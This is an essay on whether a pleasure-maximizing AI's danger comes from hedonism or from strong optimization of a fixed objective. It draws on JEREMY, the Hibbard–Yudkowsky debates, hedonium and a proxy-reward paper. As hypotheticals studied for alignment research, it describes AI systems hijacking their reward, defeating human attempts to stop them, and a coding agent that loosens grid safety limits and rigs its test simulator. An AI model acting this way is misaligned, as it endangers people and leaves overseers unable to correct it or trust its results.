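# Is a Pleasure-Maximizing AI Dangerous Because of Hedonism or Because of Strong Optimization?

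## The pleasure calculator and the pleasure-maximizing agent

In ethics, hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and displeasure the only thing bad in itself. Hedonistic act utilitarianism adds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone it affects equally. In the 2000s, researchers in machine ethics, which tries to build ethical principles into machines, wrote a small program that applied this rule to one decision at a time. By contrast, many researchers in AI alignment, who try to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as people intend, expect catastrophe if a powerful system ever pursues the same goal. The dispute is over how much of the danger comes from the goal and how much from the power of the system pursuing it.

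The two fields also differ in outlook. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) describes alignment researchers as pessimistic about the prospects of AI and machine ethicists as convinced that centuries of moral philosophy can help AI do good. This difference may explain part of their disagreement over hedonism, but the two groups were also picturing very different machines.

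A "pleasure-maximizing AI" does not have to feel pleasure itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ethical hedonism, a claim about what has value, from psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure or pain motivates us. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham held both. Only the ethical claim matters here, and a program with no feelings can apply it to the feelings of others.

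### JEREMY

The best-known pleasure calculator is JEREMY. The ethicist Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen wrote it as the first step in a longer project. The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, lists it under a 2004 workshop of the AAAI, then the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains that the team began with hedonistic act utilitarianism because it was the one theory that clearly tried to make ethics computable, and Jeremy Bentham had written of "moral arithmetic".

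JEREMY does that arithmetic on a simplified form. The user types in a description of an action and the name of a person it affects. The user then picks one of five ratings for the pleasure or displeasure that this person would get from the action, and one of three ratings for how likely that feeling is. The program converts the ratings into numbers:

| Pleasure rating | Value | Likelihood rating | Value |
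|---|---|---|---|
| Very pleasurable | 2 | Very likely | 0.8 |
| Somewhat pleasurable | 1 | Somewhat likely | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | Not very likely | 0.2 |
| Somewhat displeasurable | −1 | | |
| Very displeasurable | −2 | | |

The user does this for every person and every action under consideration. For each action, JEREMY multiplies each person's pleasure value by the matching likelihood value and adds up the products. It then displays the action with the highest total, or all of them if several tie, since tied actions are equally right according to the theory.

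Suppose someone has a free evening and could either visit a sick friend or go to a party. Visiting would very likely give the friend great pleasure, and is somewhat likely to be mildly unpleasant for the visitor. Going to the party is somewhat likely to give the person great pleasure, and would very likely leave the friend a little unhappy.

| Action | Person | Pleasure × likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
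| Visit the friend | Friend | 2 × 0.8 | 1.6 |
| | Oneself | −1 × 0.5 | −0.5 |
| | **Total** | | **1.1** |
| Go to the party | Oneself | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
| | Friend | −1 × 0.8 | −0.8 |
| | **Total** | | **0.2** |

JEREMY recommends the visit, but its recommendation depends entirely on what the user typed. If the user had entered "not very likely" instead of "very likely" for the friend's pleasure, the visit would score 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and JEREMY would recommend the party.

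The form also limits how large a score can get. The highest value for pleasure is 2 and the highest for likelihood is 0.8, so each person can raise or lower an action's total by at most 1.6. With two people involved, no action can score above 3.2, less than three times the score of an ordinary visit to a sick friend. An action that would make the friend happier than any human being has ever been still gets a 2 for pleasure, the same as a pleasant evening of conversation.

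This ceiling comes from the form and has no basis in the theory. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, follow Bentham in noting that a proper calculation would need a scale for both the intensity and the duration of pleasure. JEREMY has no separate field for duration. If it multiplied by the number of days a pleasure lasted, a long enough pleasure could outweigh anything. The form also doesn't limit the number of people. A million names, each with the top ratings, would total 1.6 million, so if a user entered an action that brought a million new people into existence to enjoy themselves, it would score very high.

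### Objectives, proxies and agents

An objective is the quantity a system uses to rank its options. JEREMY's objective is the total at the bottom of the column. A proxy is an objective that stands in for what the designers want but only partly matches it. JEREMY's total is a proxy for net pleasure because it reduces everything anyone might feel to five ratings guessed by a user. A critic of hedonism would add that net pleasure is itself only a rough proxy for a good life or a good world. On that view, better measurement could make the total match net pleasure, but net pleasure would still only partly match what is good.

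Ranking options is only one part of acting on them. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, an early discussion of how to program a robot to judge actions by their results, Gips places the robot's "ethical" component in its evaluation function, which rates how good a situation is. Predicting an action's effects is a separate job, which Gips thought extremely difficult. JEREMY only multiplies the user's estimates and compares the results. The user thinks of the actions, predicts their effects, estimates the feelings, decides whether to take the advice, and carries out the chosen action.

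A pleasure calculator is an adviser that recommends an option and leaves a person to decide and act. An agent chooses and carries out its own actions, often over many steps. Vishwanath and Slavkovik similarly define an AI agent as a computational system that can act in an environment and relies on reasoning or learning to make its decisions. Machine ethicists considered both kinds of system early on. The contents list that AAAI (2005) published for a machine ethics symposium includes a paper on the "Utilibot", an autonomous mobile robot based on utilitarianism, and another on implementing two ethical theories in software.

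### One value and one number

Hedonism is a form of value monism, the view that only one kind of thing is good in itself. PhilPapers' *Value Pluralism* page classes hedonism as monist because it treats only pleasure as valuable for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* entry, the rival view, value pluralism, holds that there are several values, which cannot be reduced to each other or to some "supervalue."

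A scalar objective, which gives each option one number, does not require value monism. A program could score each option as half its pleasure, plus three tenths of the knowledge it brings, plus a fifth of the promises it keeps. The single score would then reflect three values. The weights work like exchange rates, setting how much knowledge makes up for a given loss of pleasure. Many pluralists doubt that any such rates exist, and according to the Stanford entry, explaining how to compare different values at all is a standing difficulty for their view. The Andersons met a version of this problem when they later moved from one principle to several duties. They judged that simple linear weights could not express how the duties relate, and turned to a method that learns from examples which of two actions is preferable.

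A person can also believe in one value without believing that one scale will measure it. John Stuart Mill was a hedonist, yet he held that some pleasures are better in kind than others, a difference that is lost in Bentham's sum of units.

Vishwanath and Slavkovik remark that current AI is arguably utilitarian by design, because training a system means maximizing some function, such as accuracy or reward. That holds if "utilitarian" means only that a system ranks options by a numerical utility, but not in Bentham's sense. A spam filter that minimizes its errors, for example, has a numerical objective that doesn't include anyone's pleasure.

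### Optimization strength

Optimization strength is how far up its objective's ranking a system can push the result, given the options it can find and carry out. A simple way to put a number on part of this comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, proposed counting the possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and dividing by the number of all possible outcomes. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Taking the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal gives the answer in bits:

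bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Picking the best of 4 options is 2 bits of selection, because 4 = 2². *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, gives the example of picking the second best of 8, which is also 2 bits. Picking the best of about a million (1,048,576, or 2²⁰) is 20 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of options the winner is picked from.

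JEREMY chose between two options, the visit and the party, which is 1 bit of selection. Choosing among ten actions would be a little over 3 bits. For 20 bits, a user would have to enter about a million actions, which would take two years at one a minute, day and night.

The measure has gaps, some of which matter a good deal for comparing JEREMY with a powerful agent. It takes the set of possible outcomes as given and does not record who found them. The visit beat one other option on the typed list, but the user had already passed over thousands of other ways to spend an evening, most of them bad. A count that started from all of those would credit the final choice with many more bits, even though most of that selection happened in the user's head. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* handles the starting point by assuming a default probability for each outcome, which is roughly its probability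 if the system did nothing. A reader objected in the comments that working out the correct default is nearly the whole problem, because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the bits depend on the surroundings as much as on the system.

The measure also does not specify who carries out the winning option. In the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*, one commenter described a vastly intelligent program that runs on a disk with sensors and a power supply but cannot affect anything outside, so it would not steer the world at all. Another imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and thereby gains more optimization power than Einstein.

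The bits also don't measure how much better an outcome is or how much damage an AI does in pursuing it. They count places in a ranking, so the best of a million options may be only slightly better than the middle one. JEREMY's form has a ceiling of 3.2 for two people, so a search through a million evenings would soon run out of room for improvement. A commenter gave the example of an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. Its success counts as slightly less than 1 bit, even if the AI vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of energy collectors around a star, to power its efforts to check that the coin is really gone.

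For these reasons, a number of bits cannot by itself measure how dangerous a system is. A more useful notion is the strong optimizer, a system that finds and carries out options scoring far higher on its objective than those people would find. JEREMY neither finds options nor carries them out, but Anderson and colleagues imagined an ideal version that would come closer. They wrote that it might follow the theory better than a human being because it could do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and "consider all possible actions". They saw these as advantages, but the last would alarm an alignment researcher, because the possible actions include a great many that no user would have typed into the form.

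### What alignment researchers fear, and three explanations

An agent powerful enough to search widely for the greatest total of pleasure would probably choose something like hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. It would probably use up people and everything they care about as raw material. Human attempts to stop it would lower the expected total of pleasure, so its highest-scoring plans would include ways to defeat those attempts.

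If the fear is justified, hedonism may be at fault. If pleasure is not the only thing of value, an agent that pursues only pleasure will sacrifice everything else of value, and JEREMY had the same flaw on a scale too small to notice. The Andersons soon gave up the theory because it can permit violating individual rights to increase total pleasure. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, which defends a theory that counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasure, argues that other ethical systems are much more likely to have intuitively bad consequences. If the problem is the choice of theory, a better theory should fix it.

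Many alignment researchers would answer that this remedy fails because the fault lies in strong optimization of any fixed objective. Their standard illustration is the Golem Genie, an imaginary, unstoppable being that enforces to the letter whatever moral principles people give it. They argue that almost any set of principles omits or misstates something, and that a strong enough optimizer will find the options where the error does the most harm. On this view, pleasure is one bad objective among many, and the way to make the agent safe is to weaken its optimization or not give it a fixed objective at all.

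The remaining explanation is that JEREMY was harmless because of its limited role, so its record is not evidence for or against hedonism. The Andersons had practical reasons for beginning with programs that only give advice, and this left a person to decide whether to act on JEREMY's calculations. This is compatible with either of the other two explanations, since it accounts for the program's safety but not for what makes the agent dangerous. If it is right, we cannot infer from JEREMY's harmlessness that hedonistic act utilitarianism is safe in a machine.

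The explanations predict different results when one feature of the agent changes and the rest stay the same. Replacing its hedonism with a theory of duties should reduce the danger if hedonism was the cause, but the danger should persist if the cause was strong optimization. Adding more values to the objective would test whether the harm came from having a single value or from leaving things out. Weakening the search should help a great deal if strong optimization was the cause, but would only slow the damage if hedonism was. It is also unclear whether today's AI systems pursue fixed objectives strongly enough for any of this to apply to them.

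## The case that hedonism is at fault

Suppose engineers built a pleasure-maximizing agent that understands pleasure perfectly, never mistakes an imitation for the real thing, and does exactly what its designers programmed it to do. It would probably still create a world that most people would reject, because humans are an inefficient way to produce pleasure and the agent would have no reason to keep them. Better engineering could not prevent this, since the outcome would follow from the goal of maximizing pleasure.

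That is the strongest argument for blaming hedonism, but it works only if the pleasure is real. In many of the best-known stories about AI and happiness, the outcome involves little or no pleasure. A hedonist can object to those outcomes as strongly as anyone, so they don't count against hedonism.

### Mismeasured pleasure and real pleasure

If an AI's objective measures pleasure by something that usually accompanies it, such as smiling, the AI may produce smiles without pleasure. A better proxy would help with that problem. But when an AI maximizes real pleasure, all the pleasure it counts is felt, so anyone who dislikes the result has to object to the goal.

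*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) lists several examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In Bostrom's, an AI with the goal of making us smile paralyzes our facial muscles into constant beaming smiles, and an AI with the goal of making us happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centers of our brains. In Yampolskiy's, an AI with the goal of making all people happy lobotomizes everyone, or kills everyone because then no one is left to be unhappy.

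| Outcome | What the AI counts | Does anyone feel the pleasure? |
|---|---|---|
| Paralyzed, smiling faces | Smiles | No |
| An AI takes control of its own reward | The reward signal | No, unless the AI has feelings |
| Electrodes in pleasure centers | Activity in part of the brain | Possibly |
| Hedonium | Pleasure | Yes, by definition |

The reward signal matters because many AI systems learn from one. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* warns that a reinforcement learning agent, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward, may hijack its own reward function. If its designers meant to reward it whenever people were happy, it could give itself the reward and ignore the people.

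The electrode example is harder to classify because the fault depends on what the patient feels. If the current makes neurons fire but the patient feels little, the AI has mismeasured pleasure. If the patient feels bliss for decades, a hedonist has to approve, at least until the AI finds something that produces more pleasure.

Killing everyone doesn't usually follow from hedonistic act utilitarianism either. An empty world scores zero, and an AI that could make even one person happy would score higher by doing so. Yampolskiy's example fits a badly worded goal, such as "let there be no unhappy people".

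### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed making superintelligent machines safe by giving them emotions instead of laws to obey. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Human happiness would reinforce a machine's behavior and unhappiness would discourage it, and the machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness.

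Yudkowsky objected on the SL4 mailing list in 2003 that an imaginary drug, "euphoride", would satisfy this objective, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". These are different failures, because people on euphoride might feel real pleasure but the mannequins would feel none. He added that the AI would appear to work until it had the physical power to replace human beings.

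In his reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard argued that no intelligent machine would behave like this, because an intelligent mind builds a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions, and that model would connect human happiness with family life, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked.) A baby starts by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and comes to love its mother in a much richer way as it learns. Hibbard said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

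Yudkowsky and Hibbard took up the argument again in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. In it, he asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard objected in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it involves an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human one.

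Yudkowsky (2006) agreed in *Re: Two draft papers* that a superintelligence could tell the pictures apart. Telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a program only has to check whether the files are identical. Sorting new pictures into smiles and non-smiles is a different problem, because nothing in a picture labels it as a smile. People label some examples, but many ways of sorting the rest are consistent with those labels.

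Many ways of sorting objects can fit the same labeled examples. If objects differ only in three yes-or-no features, there are 2³ = 8 possible objects and 2⁸ = 256 ways of sorting them into two groups. If a teacher labels four of the objects, 2⁴ = 16 ways of sorting still fit every label, and the learner's built-in assumptions determine which one it uses. With real images, far more remain. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) points out that a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. If the labeled examples are human smiles on one side and frowns, cats and boats on the other, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits the examples as well as one that doesn't.

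Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the US Army, which he could not trace to a source and which may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then correctly sorted 100 new photographs, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky argued that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake from the same photographs, so more intelligence would not solve the problem.

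By then Hibbard no longer wanted to hard-wire the recognition of happiness. Instead, one set of learning processes would keep relearning what humans and their happiness look like, with human agreement as the reward, and another set would learn how to act. Yudkowsky replied that tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could then take the place of the smiley faces. In his last reply, Hibbard (2006) argued that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it valued agreement with them.

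Hibbard's answer is plausible for an AI that can get agreement only by asking people, but weaker for one that can manufacture agreement. In Yudkowsky's first reply to him (2006), the programmers frown frantically at a machine that has become superintelligent, but a vast number of molecular smiley faces outweigh their frowns. They were arguing about machines that nobody had built, and neither man convinced the other.

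Even if Yudkowsky was right about all of this, it doesn't count against hedonism. A galaxy of smiley faces contains no pleasure, so a hedonist would consider it a disaster. The same goes for another example in *Magical Categories*, in which the AI has a perfect concept of a human smile. Once it is powerful enough, it rips off someone's face, wires it into a permanent smile and starts making copies. Its objective is still only a proxy for pleasure.

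Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, raised a problem that better recognition would not solve. He thought an AI that valued human happiness would find our pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that this would not be "long-term life satisfaction", because the people we recognize as satisfied with their lives are active, have love and meaningful work, and enjoy intelligent conversation. Powell answered that he would refuse to switch the pleasure centers on because he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI would care only about what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, so the AI would take it into account.

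In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Hibbard had already proposed that machines should value expressions of long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure, and should try hardest to help the least happy people. They would also count each dead person as maximally unhappy, which would remove any motive to kill people they could not cheer up. He cited the "paradox of hedonism", the observation that people who strive for immediate pleasure do not find happiness. But the paradox concerns how human lives usually go, and a machine that controlled the brain directly could get around it.

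These changes may well protect his proposal from Powell's objection, but only by giving the machine a different goal. If pleasure is the only thing good in itself, a lifetime of electrically produced ecstasy lacks nothing of value. Someone who thinks that life is worse because it lacks love or meaningful work has rejected hedonism.

### Hedonium and the Milky Way

Powell's scenario keeps people alive, but Bostrom considered a more extreme one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which hedonistic utilitarianism is the objectively true morality. Häggström explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that a superintelligent AI would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best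 arrangement by that measure, so the AI would kill us all.

The theory offers people no protection. To use invented numbers, suppose a kilogram of hedonium yields 1,000 units of pleasure per second and a kilogram of an extremely happy person yields 1. Sparing a 70-kilogram person would mean forgoing 70 × 999 = 69,930 units every second. The AI would count the displeasure of being killed, but the hedonium could make up for that in less than a minute. A person would be safe only if no other arrangement of the same atoms could produce more pleasure.

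The argument assumes that matter arranged in some very unhuman way can feel pleasure, and that the AI can tell when it does. An AI that was wrong about this would mismeasure pleasure and fill the universe with matter that felt nothing. A real system might well fail this way long before hedonism caused any harm. Assuming that the AI understands pleasure perfectly is useful because any harm must then come from its goal.

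Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, discusses hedonium in reply to Müller and Cannon, who argued that a superintelligent AI could reason about ethics and would therefore give up a destructive goal. Häggström points out that intelligence would lead to this only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is skeptical of it.

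He then considers what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism were true. If the Tall Order also held, building a superintelligent AI would doom us, whatever goal its designers had given it. It might start out maximizing paperclips, discover that pleasure is what matters, and turn us into hedonium. If the Tall Order did not fully hold, we might be able to choose the AI's values, and would then have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

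This is strange evidence against hedonism, because it assumes that hedonism is true. If hedonism is true, a universe without us is the best one, and we call it a catastrophe partly out of loyalty to our own species. On this view, human extinction would be ethically best, though a human being could still be sad about it. Müller and Cannon thought that nobody who warns about AI holds this view, but Häggström replies that Bostrom's book comes very close to it.

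Bostrom suggested a compromise in which we let the AI turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but keep a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, for "wonderful civilizations that could last for billions of years". Humans and other animals could thrive there. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, so the preserve would reduce the possible total by about one part in a hundred billion.

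That is a tiny sacrifice, but a strict hedonistic act utilitarian could not accept it, because a galaxy's worth of pleasure is an enormous loss with nothing to balance it. They could accept the preserve only as part of a bargain, for example if people would otherwise refuse to build the AI. Anyone who wants the preserve for its own sake cares about something besides total pleasure.

### The discovery pill

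Hedonium is so remote from ordinary life that people may not trust their reactions to it. Yudkowsky's essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) raises the same issue on a human scale. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them. This surprised Stock, and Yudkowsky had not expected that reaction.

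The joy from the pill is real, so this is not a case of mismeasurement. Yudkowsky objects because he wants both a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He has similar feelings about people who fall in love with simulated characters, even if they never find out, and about a future in which an unseen puppet master arranges everyone's happiness. However pleasant the feelings were in each case, he would still think something was missing.

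He also explains why it is not enough for a hedonist to show that people usually enjoy what they value. If he takes ibuprofen so that he can finish writing a blog post, his headache goes away, but that may not be the main reason he took it. All value comes down to happiness only if nothing else matters in itself, which is a much stronger claim than that happiness always matters.

Several readers disagreed with Yudkowsky. One commented that if he values discovery and others don't, valuing it must make him happy, so happiness was the final reason after all. But this makes "happiness" mean whatever a person ultimately wants. Hedonism would then be true by definition, and a machine built on it would have to give people real discoveries as well as pleasant feelings. Another reader doubted that the pill could work, since people would look for their accomplishment and find nothing. That may be true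 of human beings today, but the objection doesn't apply to hedonium.

Yudkowsky agrees with the hedonist that experience is necessary for value, but denies that it is enough. He would not value beautiful pictures on a screen in a closed room where nobody ever saw them, and he can't think of any lifeless object that he values as an end in itself.

The essay mostly reports one person's values, and Stock's reaction shows that not everyone shares them. A committed hedonist would answer that a universe of hedonium is the best possible outcome, because it would contain more joy than all of human history and nobody in it would miss anything. On this view, we should expect creatures that evolved to care about their own survival to be horrified by it, so our horror isn't evidence about what is valuable.

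### Why the Andersons gave up hedonism

The Andersons had rejected hedonistic act utilitarianism for reasons unrelated to powerful machines. Anderson and colleagues wanted a theory that was consistent, complete, practical, and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought that hedonistic act utilitarianism was consistent and complete and could be made practical, but that it conflicted with those intuitions because it would in some cases permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Mill had tried to show that utilitarianism could account for justice, but they thought that most ethicists were not persuaded.

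JEREMY recommends the killing even with accurate measurements of pleasure. If we rate each life saved as very pleasurable, each life lost as very displeasurable, and every outcome as very likely, killing the one person scores 6.4 on JEREMY's scale and doing nothing scores −6.4. Finer ratings would change the numbers but not the recommendation. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, add that the theory considers only the likely future and ignores people's rights and what they deserve for their past actions.

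They turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 proposed a set of "prima facie" duties, each of which we should try to fulfill unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross listed seven: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favors, treat people as they deserve, do the most good, cause the least harm, and develop one's own talents. The duties to do good and to avoid harm come from utilitarianism, but Ross separated them and treated the duty to avoid harm as stronger. This accounts for the intuition that killing one person to save five is wrong.

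Ross offered only intuition for deciding what to do when duties conflict. The Andersons saw that this would let people rationalize whatever they felt like doing, and that his theory could then fail all four of their own requirements. So they had a program learn a principle from cases on which ethicists agreed. Their medical advice program, MedEthEx, used three duties from biomedical ethics and handled cases in which a patient refuses treatment. Its designers rated how far each option satisfied or violated each duty. After training on four of the 18 possible cases, it had learned a principle that covered the other 14.

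In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although he will probably die without it. The ethicists judged that the health worker should accept his decision because it is fully his own. Maximizing pleasure would probably require the worker to try again to change his mind, since a few more minutes of unwelcome persuasion would be a minor harm compared with the loss of years of life.

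A single decision by a nurse can therefore show something wrong with the theory, but the Andersons' objection and Yudkowsky's apply to different claims. Killing one person to save five is a problem for any theory that tells us to produce the largest total, whatever it counts, so a machine that counted lives instead of pleasure would also kill the one. The pill and hedonium are problems for hedonism itself, the claim that only pleasure is worth counting.

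### Replacing pleasure with well-being

The obvious remedy is to give the machine a richer goal than pleasure. Aliman and Kester consider PERMA, a measure of well-being from psychology that consists of positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. They think it implausible that people with paralyzed faces, implanted electrodes or lobotomies would meet this standard. Hedonium presumably wouldn't meet it either, because it has plenty of positive emotion but no relationships or achievements.

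Yet they argue that an AI with the goal of making all people flourish in this sense could kill everyone. It could also carry out a secret genocide that left only a few people, who flourished without knowing about it. They blame these results on a goal that counts only the well-being of the people who exist at the end and ignores how people today feel about the way the AI gets there. None of their examples involves hedonism. The case against hedonism shows that pleasure is a bad sole goal for a strong optimizer, but it gives no reason to think that well-being would be a good one.

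## The case that strong optimization of any fixed objective is at fault

If an AI that aimed to make everyone flourish could be as deadly as one that maximized pleasure, replacing pleasure with another goal may do little good. On this view, the danger comes from giving a strong optimizer any fixed objective, because a flaw in the objective that hardly matters in a weak system could ruin the world in a powerful one.

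### The Golem Genie

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* with the story of the Golem Genie. An unstoppable genie says it will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever, without exceptions. If you have none to offer, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone explains to it. The genie is named after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly as told, with results nobody intended. In one, it polishes a dish until the dish is as thin as paper.

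Muehlhauser and Helm blame the likely disaster on two properties of the genie, superpower and literalness. Its superpower lets it reshape reality and reach its goals by efficient methods that people would not expect. Its literalness means that it responds only to precise specifications of rules and values and ignores common sense. JEREMY was just as literal but had no power to act on its answers, while a powerful servant with common sense would presumably stop polishing a dish before wearing a hole in it.

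The genie represents what they call a "machine superoptimizer", a system that is very good at achieving its goals in many different environments. They avoid the word "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with good qualities such as modesty and honesty, and skill at reaching goals implies neither. A superoptimizer that made paperclips would never decide that it had made enough.

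Literalness is a particular problem for pleasure because someone has to define pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm cite a neuroscientific account in which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. A machine that maximized this gloss could rewire us to feel ecstasy while lying motionless on the ground. If its programmers instead defined pleasure as any reward signal, including signals in digital minds, it could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its reward signal to the highest number it could.

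Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that all this is an appeal to intuition and that they can't show that every moral theory would have terrible results in a superoptimizer. They also recommend one family of objectives, ideal-preference theories, as promising. These theories say that what is good for us is what we would want if we knew more and had the desires we wish we had. Yudkowsky's version, "coherent extrapolated volition", would have a machine act on what humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

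Muehlhauser and Helm list many unsolved problems with this idea. Nobody knows whose preferences to extrapolate, by what method, or whether different people's values would converge. The machine might have to do something terrible to carry out the calculation, and it might not keep the resulting values as it improved itself. Still, Muehlhauser and Helm would be unlikely to recommend ideal preferences if they thought strong optimization ruined every objective. They object that the objectives we know how to write down are wrong, and that a superoptimizer would turn those errors into severe harm.

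### True reward and proxy reward

The genie story doesn't show how precise an objective would have to be. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to calculate this. Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The agent chooses a policy, a complete plan for how to act, and the environment turns the policy into an outcome, possibly with some randomness. The true reward gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1 according to how much the designer wants it. Because nobody can write down the true reward exactly, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected score under a proxy reward.

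Both rewards depend only on the outcome. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives "consequentialist", though "outcome-based" is a more neutral name. Their theorems do not cover action-evaluating objectives, which score the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate people.

In the model, the agent knows exactly how its environment works and finds the best of all possible policies, which amounts to superpower. The agent is also literal, in a subtler sense, because the designer settles the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, and nothing the agent learns afterwards can change it. The agent may come to fully understand that the designer would hate the result, but its ranking of outcomes stays the same. Hibbard's point that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human face is therefore no objection here, since the problem doesn't depend on the agent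 misunderstanding anything.

In the model, a proxy's quality is its mutual information with the true reward, meaning the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the agent builds its proxy only from a fixed-length message sent by the designer, the mutual information cannot exceed the message's length. For example, a designer who picks one of 1,024 ready-made objectives conveys at most ten bits about what they want, because 1,024 = 2¹⁰.

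### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to a baseline they call the "contemporary value", which is the expected true reward of the best policy that contains no information about either the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It would probably fall over and lie there, which would be useless but would leave the world much as it was.

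The "primordial value" is what we get when a fully capable agent maximizes a reward function that contains no information about what we want. Suppose a superintelligent robot maximizes the output of an untrained network that converts camera images into scores. It would do everything in its power to produce whatever images happened to score highest, and the world might look nothing like ours by the time it succeeded. A robot that knew nothing would be much safer than this one.

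The safety threshold is at most the contemporary value and at least half a standard deviation above the primordial value. Any result below the threshold counts as catastrophic. An agent that wanted the opposite of what we want could do much worse than the primordial value, so a catastrophe in this sense need not be the worst possible outcome.

The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid stays as it is. If it makes random changes, the utility company's engineers would reject almost all of them. But suppose it maximizes a score that rewards fewer outages and code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The agent gets an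 excellent score while creating a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The designer can rule out these two tricks once someone has noticed them, and Marklund and colleagues agree that no particular disaster is inevitable. But they argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Their first theorem gives a minimum for the mutual information if the agent's expected result is to reach the safety threshold:

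bits ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × D(threshold ‖ primordial level)

The attainability of an outcome is the probability that an agent with full knowledge of its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. The formula uses the figure for the most attainable outcome. The primordial level is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how different two biased coins are:

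D(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

It grows without limit as q approaches zero, so a safe objective needs more bits when arbitrary objectives lead to worse results.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a simplified case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one outcome in 100 is safe and one in 1,000 is attainable. If all the outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 piles, only one pile will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in every pile. Picking out a safe outcome in one pile takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so all 1,000 piles take about 6,600 bits. An objective that led to a safe outcome only half the time would still need about 2,300 bits.

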